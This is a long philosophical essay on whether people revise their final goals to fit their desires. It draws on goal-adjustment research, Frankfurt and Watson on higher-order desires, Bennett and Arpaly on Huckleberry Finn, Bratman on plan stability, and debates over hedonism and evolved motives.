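One test of whether a means has become an end is whether someone carries on with it after the original end has gone. She has to know that the end has gone, and the activity must not serve another of her goals, as running does if it also calms her down. The test has to last long enough for a mere habit to fade. It also helps if carrying on takes effort or ingenuity, because habits depend heavily on familiar surroundings, while someone who wants a thing for itself will look for new ways to get it. The banker's longing for the sea is hard to explain as habit, since nothing in a bank would trigger a sailor's habits.

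Suppose Daniel takes up the cello to win a music scholarship, which he wants because it would pay for a medical degree. He wins it, and nobody asks him to play again. Playing for another month would prove little, but if he is still playing three years later, in a new city where he has to pay for a practice room and knows no other musicians, playing has almost certainly become an end in itself.

But this doesn't show whether Daniel's earlier end has changed, since he may want to be a doctor as much as ever. To find out, researchers would have to see what he does when medicine and the cello conflict. If he gives up medicine because it leaves him too little time to practise, and no longer thinks of himself as having failed, then the cello, which he took up for the sake of medicine, has displaced it. The free-choice studies that Fishbach and Woolley describe don't go on to test this kind of conflict.

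How much people enjoy a means can also affect whether they keep pursuing the end. Fishbach and Woolley asked people in January how much they enjoyed pursuing their New Year's resolutions and how important the resolutions were. Two months later, enjoyment predicted who had kept to them, but importance did not. *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time, Culture, and Goal Domains* also explores a lack of intrinsic motivation as one reason people abandon their goals. However, someone who stops going to the gym in February may only have lapsed, without giving up the end.

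### Sour grapes

A person may also stop wanting an end because no means to it works. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster analysed this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), which takes its title from the fable of the fox and the grapes. Elster calls the process adaptive preference formation, in which people's wants shrink to fit what they can get. (Taken literally, the fox who calls the grapes sour has only changed a belief. He still likes sweet grapes, and would be a better example if he had gone off grapes altogether.)

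Elster distinguishes adaptive preference formation, or sour grapes, from character planning, in which people deliberately shape their own wants, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. In sour grapes, the discomfort of wanting something unattainable changes the want without the person intending it, much as in dissonance theory. Someone who engages in character planning has a higher-order desire to want what she can have, and sets out to satisfy it. Elster thinks sour grapes tends to make people think less of what they can't have, while character planning aims to make them think more of what they can have. A man who can't have children might come to regard children as a nuisance, or he might teach himself to take more pleasure in his nieces.

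He also distinguishes adaptive preferences from learned ones. Someone who has lived in both the city and the country may have learned that she prefers the country, and moving back to the city wouldn't reverse that preference. If she prefers the country only because she could never afford the city, her preference may well reverse when she can.

A change of goal normally doesn't count as an upward revision if it results from new information about what leads to what, such as the discovery that no means works. This is right for instrumental goals. But learning that a final goal can't be achieved gives someone a reason to stop trying, not a reason to stop wanting it. The man who hoped to give his sister penicillin would still want her to live after hearing that there was none left. So if someone stops valuing a final goal because she can't achieve it, her new belief doesn't explain the whole change.

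A defender can reply that the revision claim covers only changes made for the sake of another goal, and that sour grapes is a process nobody chooses. This is a fair reading, but it excludes what may be a common way for ends to change. Character planning is harder to exclude. A man who trains himself not to want children for the sake of his peace of mind changes one end for the sake of another, and he never wanted children as a means to peace of mind.

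### Letting go and starting again

Psychologists who study unattainable goals have been more interested in whether giving up is good for people. In 2003, Carsten Wrosch and colleagues distinguished goal disengagement, which is ending both one's efforts towards a goal and one's attachment to it, from goal re-engagement, which is taking up another goal. Jochen Brandtstädter, who studied how people cope with ageing, contrasted changing one's circumstances to fit one's goals with accommodative coping, in which one changes the goals instead. Accommodative coping includes lowering one's aspirations, as in Carver and Scheier's model of drifting standards, but also revising one's priorities among values.

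Riddell and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes of goal adjustment*, combined 1,421 results from 235 studies. They looked at disengagement, re-engagement and a general willingness to adjust one's goals, which they call flexibility. The average correlations with wellbeing and with distress (depression, anxiety, stress and the like) were:

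| | Wellbeing | Distress |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | −0.03 | −0.12 |
| Re-engagement | 0.26 | −0.21 |
| Flexibility | 0.33 | −0.27 |

All of these except the first were statistically significant. People who let goals go more readily are slightly less distressed, but no happier. The relationship with distress is weak, since a correlation of −0.12 accounts for only about 1.4% of the variation. People who take up new goals are both less distressed and happier. Riddell and colleagues rate the evidence as low to moderate in quality, because most of the studies measured everything at a single point in time, results varied widely between studies, and some of the averages showed signs of publication bias.

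Trouble in pursuing a goal seems to make people give it up. Disengagement correlated at 0.36 with being in an "action crisis", in which repeated setbacks leave someone torn between carrying on and giving up. It correlated at 0.45 with negative feedback about whether the goal was suitable, though this figure comes from only three samples.

### Whether the abandoned goals were ends

In most of these studies, researchers did not ask whether people had wanted the abandoned goal for its own sake. They usually measured disengagement with Wrosch's Goal Adjustment Scale, on which people report how easily they reduce their effort and commitment when they have to stop pursuing an important goal. The scale has no items about what the goal was or what it was for.

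This makes the results hard to use as evidence for or against the revision claim. As Riddell and colleagues point out, a person can re-engage by finding another means to the same higher goal, by settling for a reduced version of the original goal, or by forming a new higher goal. Someone who replaces running with walking for the sake of her health, and so changes a lower goal to suit a higher one, could get the same questionnaire score as someone who gives up hope of ever having a family and may have lost an end. Riddell and colleagues call this lack of clarity about a goal's level a key limitation of the research.

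Some of the cited experiments fit well with the claim that people change only lower goals for the sake of higher ones. When researchers made a lower goal unattainable, people who gave it up often made more progress towards their larger aim. But those experiments concern goals that already serve a larger aim, so they can't show what happens to final goals.

Research on autonomous goals, which fit a person's own interests and sense of who she is, is slightly more relevant. Earlier studies found that people have more trouble giving up these goals. Riddell and colleagues grouped autonomous motivation with other factors that help people pursue a goal. The group had only a weak negative correlation with disengagement (−0.13), and no single factor in it had a significant one. In any case, an autonomous goal can still be a means, as when a keen young chemist studies entirely by her own choice in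 order to cure a disease.

Jutta Heckhausen, Wrosch and William Fleeson (2001) studied a goal that many people want for its own sake, having a child. They compared women approaching the age at which childbearing becomes unlikely with women who had passed it, and found signs that childless women past that age had disengaged from the goal. This evidence is more relevant than most, but it comes from comparing different women, and someone can give up a plan and still wish it had worked. Riddell and colleagues similarly say that a person who stops looking for a romantic partner and concentrates on self-improvement may still not have let go of the original goal months or years later.

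To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to observe people while the goal is out of reach and again after it becomes possible. Suppose the runner wants to run a marathon for its own sake, and a hip injury rules it out. Three years later, a new operation would let her run one.

| What happened to her goal | While she can't run | When the operation becomes available |
|---|---|---|
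| She shelved it | She minds missing the marathon | She has the operation and trains |
| Sour grapes | She sincerely thinks marathons are pointless | She probably starts to want it again |
| A lasting change | She doesn't mind | She isn't interested |

Her aim is unchanged in the first row. In the other two, the failure of her means has changed what she wants, at least for a time. A study that measured only how much she trained during those three years would give the same result for all three rows.

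### Wanting what one's job provides

Researchers studying work values have followed the same people for longer. Their findings are relevant to higher goals because Höchli and colleagues consider a person's highest goals very similar to her values, and describe them as relatively stable.

Jeylan Mortimer and Jon Lorence (1979) surveyed men shortly before they graduated from the University of Michigan and again ten years later. Men who earned more came to care more about income and other external rewards, and men with more autonomy came to care more about having interesting work. Monica Kirkpatrick Johnson (2001) used a national survey that followed American high-school seniors into adulthood. As they got older, they tended to rate many rewards of work as less important than they had at school, and came to value the ones their jobs provided more. In 2012, Johnson, Rayna Sage and Mortimer extended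 this research to people whose careers ran into difficulty around the time of the recession, and again found that experience at work affected what people valued in it.

People also choose jobs that suit their values, but these studies measured values before people started the jobs, so that choice can't easily explain the whole pattern. The pattern is also not what we would expect if work only met fixed needs, because on Maslow's theory someone who has plenty of a thing should become less preoccupied with it.

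The changes resemble both means becoming ends and ends being given up. A worker who comes to care about autonomy after getting some is a little like Mill's lover of virtue, and one who stops caring about promotion after being passed over may have sour grapes. But the surveys measured how important each reward was to people, not what they wanted it for. Someone who cares less about pay once she has paid off her mortgage has changed only a means. Interesting work and helping others are more plausible final goals, but even there, survey answers make it hard to distinguish sour grapes from learning. For example, a graduate who thought he wanted to manage people may discover, without any disappointment, that he prefers not to.

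### Giving up an end for the sake of wellbeing

A defender of the hierarchical view can say that people give up a hopeless end for the sake of a higher one, usually their own wellbeing. Riddell and colleagues' review seems to support this, since it found that letting go correlates with slightly less distress. But people can benefit from a change without having made it for that benefit. Wellbeing must also have been the higher goal before they gave up the end. If a woman wanted a child for the sake of her wellbeing, she should have been willing to take a pill that would make her equally content without one, and many people who want children would refuse it.

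Researchers could ask people this kind of question before those people know whether they will achieve their goal. If someone would refuse the pill, wellbeing is not the higher goal for them. If they later stop wanting the original goal, a defender of the hierarchical view can't explain that as a change made for the sake of wellbeing.

For everybody else, researchers would need to know why they gave up the goal. To find out, they could truthfully tell half of the participants that people who give up unattainable goals tend to be less distressed, and the other half that such people tend to be no happier. If people give up in order to feel better, more of the first group should give up. If failure weakens the desire without their intending it, as in Elster's process, this information should make little difference. Relieving participants' distress and seeing whether they kept the goal would not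 separate the two explanations. Elster's process also depends on discomfort, so both predict that people in less distress would keep the goal longer.

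## Whether a higher goal has authority over a lower one

A defender of the hierarchy can admit that people sometimes change a higher aim to suit a desire, but still hold that doing so is always a mistake. On this view, a desire that conflicts with a considered aim should always give way.

A higher goal plainly has authority over a desire that is purely a means to it. If the runner wants to run only to be fit, it would make no sense for her to lower her standard of fitness so that running could still meet it. But the desires that conflict with a higher goal are seldom pure means. Franklin did not want the cod for the sake of his principle, and Miriam had come to love teaching whether or not it was useful. The defender needs some other reason to rank the higher goal above desires like these, and one candidate is what the person thinks of her own desires.

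### Desires about desires

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, sets out to say how persons differ from other creatures that have desires. His theory uses four terms:

- A first-order desire is a desire to do or not to do something, such as taking a drug.
- A person's will is the first-order desire that moves her to act, or would move her if she acted.
- A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain desire.
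- A second-order volition is a desire that a certain desire should be one's will.

Frankfurt distinguishes wanting to have a desire from wanting that desire to move one to act, which he calls a second-order volition. He gives the example of a doctor who treats addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what their craving was like. The doctor wants to feel drawn to the drug, but he doesn't want to take it, and he may arrange things so that he can't. He has a second-order desire for the craving but no second-order volition. A man who wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be the one that moves him does have a second-order volition.

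Frankfurt calls a creature with no second-order volitions a wanton, and thinks that all animals and very young children are wantons. He then imagines three addicts who have the same irresistible craving:

| Addict | Which desire he wants to be his will | What happens when he takes the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | The desire to abstain | He feels that a force other than his own has moved him |
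| Wanton | He has no preference | His strongest desire wins, and he doesn't care which one it was |
| Willing | The desire for the drug | He acts freely, though the craving would have moved him anyway |

None of the three addicts has a free will, because none could act on a different desire. But the willing addict has the will he wants, so Frankfurt thinks he may be morally responsible for taking the drug.

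The hierarchy of first- and second-order desires is different from the hierarchy of means and ends. A wanton addict has no second-order volitions, but he can still plan. He may borrow money to pay a dealer for the drug, so he has higher and lower goals.

The doctor's second-order desire is a means to satisfying a first-order one. He wants to crave the drug because he thinks this will help him treat his patients well, which is his higher goal and the object of a first-order desire. If he learned that the craving would make him a worse doctor, he would stop wanting it, changing a lower goal for the sake of a higher one. So even if second-order desires have authority, this doesn't give authority to the goals at the top of a means-end hierarchy.

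Frankfurt also doesn't claim that second-order volitions are wise. He says in a footnote that a person may form them capriciously, without serious thought, and that they need not express a moral view. A second-order volition shows which desire a person sides with, but not whether she ought to side with it.

### One more desire in the contest

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) asks why anyone has to care about their second-order volitions. These are desires too, so adding one to a conflict only adds another competing desire. Suppose the unwilling addict also wishes he could stop reproaching himself and let the craving win. He then has two conflicting second-order desires and would need a third-order desire to choose between them. He might have conflicting desires at that level as well, or he might not care which second-order desire wins, just as the wanton doesn't care whether his craving wins.

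Frankfurt had foreseen this regress and answered that when a person commits herself decisively to one of her desires, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, and no further question arises. Watson found this either arbitrary or self-defeating. It is arbitrary if the person merely refuses to ask the further question, because that doesn't answer it. It is self-defeating if decisive commitment is what matters, because people can commit directly to a course of action without considering their desires. The runner, for example, usually asks whether to run tonight and rarely asks which desire she wants to be moved by.

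Watson instead distinguishes what people value from what they merely desire. A person's values are the principles and ends that she would describe, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as making up a good and defensible life. A mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath sees nothing in favour of doing so, and she doesn't count her urge as even an outweighed reason.

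This gives considered aims some authority, but less than the defender wants. Watson thinks that many activities are valuable only because people have appetites for them. Someone who lived on tasteless capsules and never felt hungry would be missing something, even though no principle required her to enjoy eating. He adds that what feels like a principle may be left over from a person's upbringing. A woman may shrink from divorce because she learned as a child that it is wicked, even though she now sees no reason to stay married. Her scruple then has no more authority than a craving. Watson later softened even this view, conceding that a person may freely do something she doesn't value most, according to the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Frankfurt II*.

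Frankfurt came to rely less on orders of desire and more on wholeheartedness, the state of a person who is no longer divided about which desire to side with. Another set of notes from MIT OpenCourseWare mentions his comparison with checking a sum. A person could keep checking forever, but it isn't arbitrary to stop once she is sure of the answer and expects any further check to agree. In later work Frankfurt described wholeheartedness as a kind of satisfaction, in which a person has no restless wish to change her condition. Since this satisfaction is the absence of a wish and not a further desire, nobody has to ask whether she endorses it.

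Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, accepts that these ideas stop the regress, but argues that identification is too strong and satisfaction too weak to define what a person is. The problem for authority is that a sum has a right answer no matter who checks it, while a wholehearted person has only stopped arguing with herself. Franklin seems to have been wholehearted by the time he ate the cod, but a person may stop arguing with herself because she is tired or hungry.

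### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

If considered aims always had authority over desires, Huckleberry Finn should have betrayed his friend. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. As they get near the place where Jim will be legally free, Huck starts to feel guilty for helping to rob Jim's owner, who never did him any harm. Jim then says he will steal his children out of slavery if he can't buy them. This horrifies Huck, who thinks of the children as the property of a man he doesn't even know.

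Huck decides to paddle ashore and report Jim, and at once feels "light as a feather". As he sets off, Jim calls him the best friend he ever had. Huck feels sick, but still thinks he has to do it. Then two men hunting for runaway slaves ask him whether the man on his raft is white or black. He tries to tell them, but the words won't come, and he says the man is white. Afterwards he feels he has done wrong, but he reckons he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up. So he resolves to stop bothering about right and wrong and do whatever comes handiest.

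Huck resembles the unwilling addict. He wants his sense of duty to move him, but a feeling moves him instead, and he blames his own weakness. Frankfurt's early theory seems to imply that the feeling is a force other than his own. Watson's test gives a similar result, because the only principles Huck could state in a calm moment are those of a society that kept slaves.

Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, reads the episode as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, which sympathy wins. By sympathy he means any kind of fellow-feeling, and he insists that it is not a judgement about what one ought to do. He notices that all of Huck's reasons are on the side of conscience, and that Huck never thinks that friendship might give Jim a claim on him.

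Bennett compares Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who commanded the Nazi concentration camps. On Bennett's account, Himmler had some human sympathies but thought his principles required him to act against them. He spoke of this as a heavy burden and suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions. If desires should always give way to considered aims, then Himmler did as he should and Huck did not.

Bennett still thinks principles should sometimes override feelings. A mother who can't bear her sick child's screams may be wrong to keep the doctor away. He thinks it was right to fight for the Allies in the Second World War, and that a soldier was right not to let each ghastly incident turn him into a pacifist. Principles also help people through times when they feel little for anyone. In Bennett's view, Huck failed to see that he could keep his principles under review by checking them against his sympathies.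 He could have decided that helping Jim wasn't theft, because nobody can own a person.

That would have been an upward revision, or close to it, since a feeling would have changed a principle that conflicted with it. In Twain's novel, Huck instead breaks his principle and then gives up on principles altogether. Bennett's example of someone who did change his principles is the poet Wilfred Owen, who began the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier and became nearly a pacifist. In one poem, Owen describes watching a man choke in a gas attack and calls it a lie that dying for one's country is sweet and fitting. Bennett admits that he can't document this change of conscience in detail.

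Some people instead adjust their feelings to match their principles, as the defender of the hierarchy recommends. The eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards wrote that the saints in heaven will feel no pity for the damned, because they will know that pity isn't fitting. Someone who managed this would have a perfectly consistent mind, but he would have no way left to notice that a principle was wrong.

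### Whether Huck's sympathy was only a feeling

Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck deserves more credit than this. She calls his case inverse akrasia, which means acting against one's better judgement when the action is right and the judgement is wrong. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly (2002) asks why people sometimes praise one person more than another for the same action, and answers that it depends on whether the person responded to the reasons that made the action right. On her reading, Huck's weeks on the raft have led him to see Jim as a person much like himself. He never puts this into words or concludes that slavery is wrong, but it is why he can't turn Jim in. A boy who told the same lie only to avoid an awkward conversation would deserve no praise for it.

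If Arpaly is right, Huck's feeling, unlike his principle, was connected to what mattered morally. *Neoptolemus and Huck Finn Reconsidered* offers a third reading, in which Huck's failure to report Jim is a moral incapacity rather than weakness. He can't report him because of the kind of person he is.

Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, develop a general theory from cases like this. They think a person deserves more praise or blame for an action the better its motives are integrated into her whole personality, and they reject the idea that her real self consists of her reflective judgements or her higher-order volitions. Motives are well integrated if they are deep and don't conflict with other deep beliefs and desires. On this view, a desire can express a person better than her principle does. Huck's concern for Jim affects much of what he does, whereas he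 picked up his principle from the people around him and never examined it.

This is a good reply to anyone who says that Huck's feeling wasn't really his, but it doesn't show that he ought to have followed it. A desire's depth is evidence of what someone cares about, but people can care deeply about the wrong things. Suppose a man's hatred of foreigners runs through his whole personality, and he is polite to them only because his teachers told him to be. His hatred expresses him better, but he should still be polite.

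### A missing principle

A defender can say that Huck merely lacks a better principle. If he believed that nobody can own another person, he would help Jim with a clear conscience, and his desire would match his highest aim. James Montmarquet similarly argues that Huck's action isn't praiseworthy because he lacks the belief that he should help Jim and so doesn't act on it. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) rejects this conclusion. Kleist (2008), in *Huck Finn the Inverse Akratic*, partly reconciles these views by connecting Huck's empathy with a principle of justice.

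Huck would surely be better off with the better principle, as the defender says, but he doesn't have it, so it can't be the higher goal that settles his conflict. His own principles gave him no reason to look for it either. Almost the only sign he had that something was wrong was that he felt sick when he tried to obey them. If he ought to have found a better principle, he ought to have let that feeling count against the one he had, which the defender says a person should never do.

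### Experience as evidence about ends

Bennett describes feelings as putting pressure on principles, but that doesn't explain why anyone should give in to the pressure. Elijah Millgram's idea of practical induction offers an explanation. In practical induction, people generalize from particular cases about what is worth pursuing, just as in ordinary induction they generalize about how things are.

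Millgram gives the example of Michelle, who brings a tree back to life. She learns from experience that this is pleasurable, and that the pleasure comes from the challenge. The second lesson is more useful because it applies beyond trees. If she finds other challenges rewarding too, she has reason to take on new kinds of difficult work and to revise a plan to retire early and rest.

Millgram treats pleasure as a sign that something is worth having, which lets him answer the objection that Michelle wanted pleasure all along and has only discovered a new means to it. A scientist uses a thermometer reading as evidence about something else, and Michelle can likewise use her pleasure as evidence that challenges are worth having. She may then want challenges for their own sake.

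Like any induction, this can go wrong. Michelle would be rash to rearrange her life because of one tree. An addict has had hundreds of satisfying experiences of his drug, but he was craving it each time, so they are little evidence of whether it would be worth having without the craving. The evidence must also be relevant to the conclusion. Michelle's pleasure is evidence that reviving trees is rewarding, but not evidence about whether she had a right to dig up the tree.

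In Richardson's method, a person revises her ends according to how well they fit together. The method could use experiences of this kind, since otherwise her ends might fit together perfectly and still make her miserable.

### Reasons to keep a plan

A person who treated every new liking as a reason to reconsider her ends would finish very little. Michael Bratman has given the most developed account of why she shouldn't. His *Planning and the Stability of Intention* starts from the fact that people have little time and attention for deliberating, and need to coordinate what they do. If the runner has told a friend to meet her at the track, both of them rely on her not reconsidering at six o'clock whether to go. So it is reasonable for her to have habits of not reconsidering, and to follow them without weighing each case.

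Such habits can look like rule-worship, in which someone keeps to a rule even when she can see that breaking it would be better. Bratman tries to avoid this by limiting the argument to cases where the person doesn't reconsider. If she does reconsider, as she sometimes should, for example after spraining her ankle, good habits don't justify her in ignoring her conclusion. They only justify her in not reconsidering.

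She may think again and find that she now prefers the dinner. Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, describes the two standard views of what she should do then, both of which Bratman rejects. On the first, "resolution", she should keep to the plan, which he considers too rigid. On the second, "sophistication", she should follow her present ranking of the options, which he considers too loose. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999), Bratman argues roughly that she should keep to the plan if, once it was over, she would be glad to have kept to it and would regret having dropped it.

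The toxin in the title comes from a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay you a fortune in the morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make you ill for a day. You don't have to drink it to keep the money. Bratman's rule separates this case from temptation:

| Plan | What the person prefers when the time comes | What she would think afterwards | Bratman's rule |
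|---|---|---|---|
| To run on Tuesday | Going to dinner | She would regret having missed the run | Keep the plan |
| To drink the toxin | Not drinking it | She would regret having drunk it | Drop the plan |

In both cases she formed a plan and later prefers to drop it, so neither standard answer can treat them differently.

Bratman's reasons for keeping a goal stable don't depend on its rank. They apply to Tuesday's run as much as to the aim of being healthy, because people rely on both. A goal at either level may deserve more stability if more plans depend on it.

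Regret is also an imperfect guide, because a person whose aims have changed may have lost the ones that would have made him regret the change. Mill's miser, at sixty, is glad he never travelled. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, focuses on a more specific kind of regret, in which a person looks back and can't see how she could have trusted her own intention. This at least draws attention to her state when she formed the intention. But the miser may not feel this kind of regret either, so it would help to ask someone who shared his old aims and knew how he lost them.

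### Telling a revision from an excuse

These arguments suggest some tests for a person who is about to change an aim because of a desire.

| Question | Sign of an excuse | Sign of a reasonable revision |
|---|---|---|
| Does the feeling bear on what the aim is about? | The smell of dinner changes a view about killing | Living with Jim changes a view about slavery |
| How much experience lies behind it? | One evening | Years, including bad days |
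| Does she hold the new view when the desire is absent? | Only when she is tempted | On a full stomach too |
| Does she accept what else follows from it? | It covers just the case in hand | She applies it where it costs her something |
| Would she regret the change? | Yes, by the next morning | No, and neither would a friend who shared the old aim |

None of the questions is about which goal is higher. Franklin fails the first two. He may pass the third, since he went on eating meat, but the excuse may only have become a habit. He fails the fourth, because his argument about fish that eat other fish did not justify eating mutton. Holton's tempted people fail the third, because their judgement shifts only while the temptation lasts.

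Huck's case shows that the tests can disagree. Suppose he had decided on the raft that slavery was wrong. His feeling was relevant to the question and rested on weeks in Jim's company, and the new view would have required him to accept something he disliked, Jim's plan to steal the children. But alone on shore a month later, among people who thought as he used to, he might well have gone back to believing that he had robbed Jim's owner. The third test works badly for someone whose calm opinions are only those of his neighbours, so it would be a mistake to let it outweigh the first.

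Miriam's last change, when she stopped requiring her career to be useful, is harder to judge. She has plenty of experience, her view doesn't change in the holidays, and she would apply it equally to a surgeon who loved operating on people who hardly needed it. But whether her enjoyment is relevant depends on why she wanted a useful career. If she expected usefulness to make her own life a good one, ten years of teaching are excellent evidence that she was partly wrong. If she wanted it for the sake of the people she would help, her enjoyment is irrelevant, as Franklin's appetite was to whether he should eat the cod.

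## Whether a hidden higher goal explains the exceptions

A defender of the strict hierarchy can say that Miriam always wanted a useful career for the sake of her own pleasure, without realizing it. At twenty she expected useful work to please her most. Ten years in the classroom taught her that she enjoyed teaching whether or not it was useful, so she dropped the requirement that her work be useful. If so, her apparent upward revision was really a change to a lower goal for the sake of a higher one.

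In general form, the defence runs:

1. People often don't know why they want what they want.
2. So an aim that a person sincerely calls final may be a means to a deeper goal she has never noticed.
3. If she held the aim for the sake of the deeper goal, and changed it because the change served that goal better, she changed a lower goal for the sake of a higher one.
4. Every apparent upward revision is a case of this kind.

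The first three steps are reasonable. The fourth is a large empirical claim, because the deeper goal has to explain both the old aim and the change. Hunger explains why Franklin ate the cod but not why he had refused fish before, so the defender needs a different goal that explains both.

### Pleasure

The oldest candidate for the hidden goal is pleasure. According to psychological hedonism, people want only pleasure and the absence of pain for their own sake. A hedonist could say that Franklin avoided meat because killing animals distressed him, and ate the cod when its smell led him to expect more pleasure from eating it than pain from guilt.

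Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, attacked this view in sermons he published in 1726. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People enjoy food when they are hungry, revenge when they are angry, and a friend's good news when they care about the friend.
2. In each case the pleasure comes from getting something the person already wanted. Someone who cared nothing for the friend would not enjoy the news.
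3. So the desire for the thing comes first, and makes the pleasure possible.
4. So people want things other than pleasure.

In 1958 the philosopher Joel Feinberg made a similar point with an imaginary man who cares about nothing except his own happiness. The man has no interest in sport, art, work or other people, so he has nothing to be happy about.

The second premise isn't true of every pleasure, since the smell of lilac can please a passer-by who wanted nothing from it. The philosopher Elliott Sober found a more serious gap in the argument. Hedonists agree that people want food, but think they want it because they expect to enjoy it. Butler has shown that the desire for food comes before the pleasure of eating, but a desire for pleasure could have come even earlier.

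Sober's reply works better for food than for friendship. If a woman wants her friend to do well only because the news would please her, the hedonist has to explain why it would please her. He can answer that people are simply built to enjoy their friends' success, as they are built to enjoy sugar. That may be true, so Butler hasn't refuted hedonism. But he has removed the main reason for believing it, since people can enjoy getting what they want without having wanted it for the enjoyment.

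Robert Nozick's experience machine (1974) is a more direct test. The machine would give a person any experiences she liked for the rest of her life while she floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse, though a hedonist should accept. But when Felipe De Brigard asked people in 2010 to imagine they were already in such a machine and could leave, roughly half chose to stay. Some of the reluctance to plug in may therefore be reluctance to change one's life.

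### Basic needs

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory attributes much of human behaviour to needs for competence, autonomy and close relationships. A defender might say that Miriam's aims all served her need for competence, which she could eventually meet by teaching well.

Murayama and Jach (2025), in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, object that such needs are black boxes. If people explore because they have a need to master their surroundings, we still don't know what that need is or how it makes anyone explore. Murayama and Jach describe a model that produces the same behaviour without it:

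- The learner notices a gap in what it knows and estimates how rewarding it would be to fill it.
- If the estimate is high enough, the learner looks for the information.
- Finding the information is rewarding, which raises the value the learner gives to similar information.
- Its new knowledge reveals further gaps, so it keeps looking.

An observer would think this learner was striving for competence, but nothing in the model represents competence as a goal. So behaviour that serves a need is weak evidence that the person is pursuing that need.

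The same point applies to rationalization, which a defender might explain by a hidden goal of feeling consistent. Murayama and Jach cite a 1996 network model by Thomas Shultz and Mark Lepper that reproduced various findings about cognitive dissonance without any motive to be consistent.

Other psychologists still think high-level motives are real. Sheldon and Ryan (2025) argue that an explanation of behaviour has to consider what people are trying to do, and that the computational approach assumes motives without naming them. Murayama and Jach partly concede this, since their learner could be said to have a motive to seek rewarding information. Scarantino (2025) argues in *Motivational constructs* that a high-level motive can still be a cause after researchers have worked out the processes beneath it. That seems right, since a thermostat's setting affects a room's temperature even though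 an engineer can explain everything in terms of wires.

But even if all three needs are real, no fourth need settles which matters more when they conflict. A job might give Miriam more autonomy but take her away from her family. If she relaxes her standard of closeness to suit her wish for autonomy, a defender of the hierarchy still has to find a goal above both.

### Bodily balance and reward

Another candidate is the body's balance, which Powers represented with inherited variables such as those affected by food and water. In 1950 Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby found that hungry rats learned to run to saccharin, and kept running to it, even though it is sweet but has no food value. Bodily needs probably explain why rats like sweet things, but a rat can evidently pursue sweetness even when doing so meets no such need.

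Reward is a more promising candidate because it applies to everything people choose. *Cui bono?* (2013), a commentary on a theory of competing goals, cites evidence that the desirability of things as different as food, money, pain and attractive faces is consistently associated with activity in a single region of the brain. People need a way to compare such things because they can't do everything at once.

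"Reward" has two meanings. If it means a pleasant feeling, then the claim that reward is the higher goal is hedonism again. If it means whatever makes an animal more likely to repeat what it has just done, reward explains how people come to have goals but isn't itself a goal. Someone could compare all her options on a common scale and still want several things for their own sake.

### What evolution favoured and what people want

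Dubourg, Chambon and Nicolas Baumard offer the most detailed version of the defence in their commentary on Murayama and Jach. They agree that psychologists should open the black boxes, but think evolutionary psychology already does so. To explain hunger, for example, researchers study quantities the mind takes into account, such as a food's calories and the time it takes to find.

Dubourg and Chambon put evolved motives like hunger, curiosity, shame and love at the top of the hierarchy, where they determine the value of the goals below. People did not evolve a desire to fill in job applications, but they can learn that an application leads to a job and a job to something they have an evolved motive to want. Dubourg and Chambon suggest that the evolved motive itself rewards this learning. People can therefore acquire an almost unlimited number of means to a few ends. They need not be aware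 of these ends, which is what a defender of hidden goals needs to claim.

The title of the commentary describes motivation as running from "proximal (means) to ultimate (ends)", but "ultimate" can mislead. Biologists give an ultimate explanation of a trait when they explain why natural selection favoured it, whereas philosophers use "ultimate end" to mean a final goal. Sex evolved because it leads to offspring, but a couple who use contraception aren't having sex for the sake of offspring. The psychiatrist George Ainslie points out in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards* (2024) that birth control can make people better off while reducing how many children they have. He concludes that the connection between what people find rewarding and what helps them reproduce is purely historical.

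Dubourg and Chambon mostly avoid this confusion, because the goals they put at the top are motives that people have, such as curiosity, rather than reproduction. But the hierarchy then has many highest goals, and these can conflict. Neuberg and Schaller (2014), in *The Selfish Goal Meets the Selfish Gene*, list evolved motives for eating, self-protection, avoiding disease, making friends, finding a mate, keeping a mate and raising children, and say that progress on one can hinder another. If a woman wants to visit a friend who has flu, her motives for friendship and for avoiding disease conflict, and the list includes no higher goal to settle the conflict.

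Having several highest goals also makes Franklin's case harder to explain. Dubourg and Chambon count respect for one's duties among the evolved motives, so perhaps he refused fish out of duty and ate the cod out of hunger. He would then have changed an aim that served one evolved motive for the sake of another, though neither motive was above the other. The defence would work only if a single motive explained both choices.

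Marco Del Giudice, an evolutionary psychologist who also responded to Murayama and Jach, thinks evolved goals aren't in a person's hierarchy. On his account, people mentally represent their everyday goals and arrange them in a hierarchy, but they don't represent evolved goals, which are built into separate systems. These systems influence behaviour through emotions. Fear, for instance, introduces an urgent goal of avoiding danger. The person weighs this goal by its urgency and its fit with her existing goals, and may rearrange her hierarchy to include it. If he is right, evolved motives make upward revision easier to understand, because an emotion can reorder a person's goals without being a higher goal that they serve.

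### A top goal that fits every choice

These candidates have another problem, which is that a defender can usually make any of them fit whatever a person does. Here is an invented record of four decisions by the runner, with three top goals that might explain them:

| What she did | Pleasure | Status | Bodily balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in the rain when she could have stayed in | She loves the glow afterwards | Her colleagues admire runners | She had sat at a desk all day |
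| Went to a late dinner and missed a run | She enjoys her friends | Her friends are well connected | She was hungry |
| Read at home and missed a party | Crowds bore her | Nobody important was going | She needed rest |
| Gave up her aim of running a marathon | Training had stopped being fun | She would have finished last | She was worn out |

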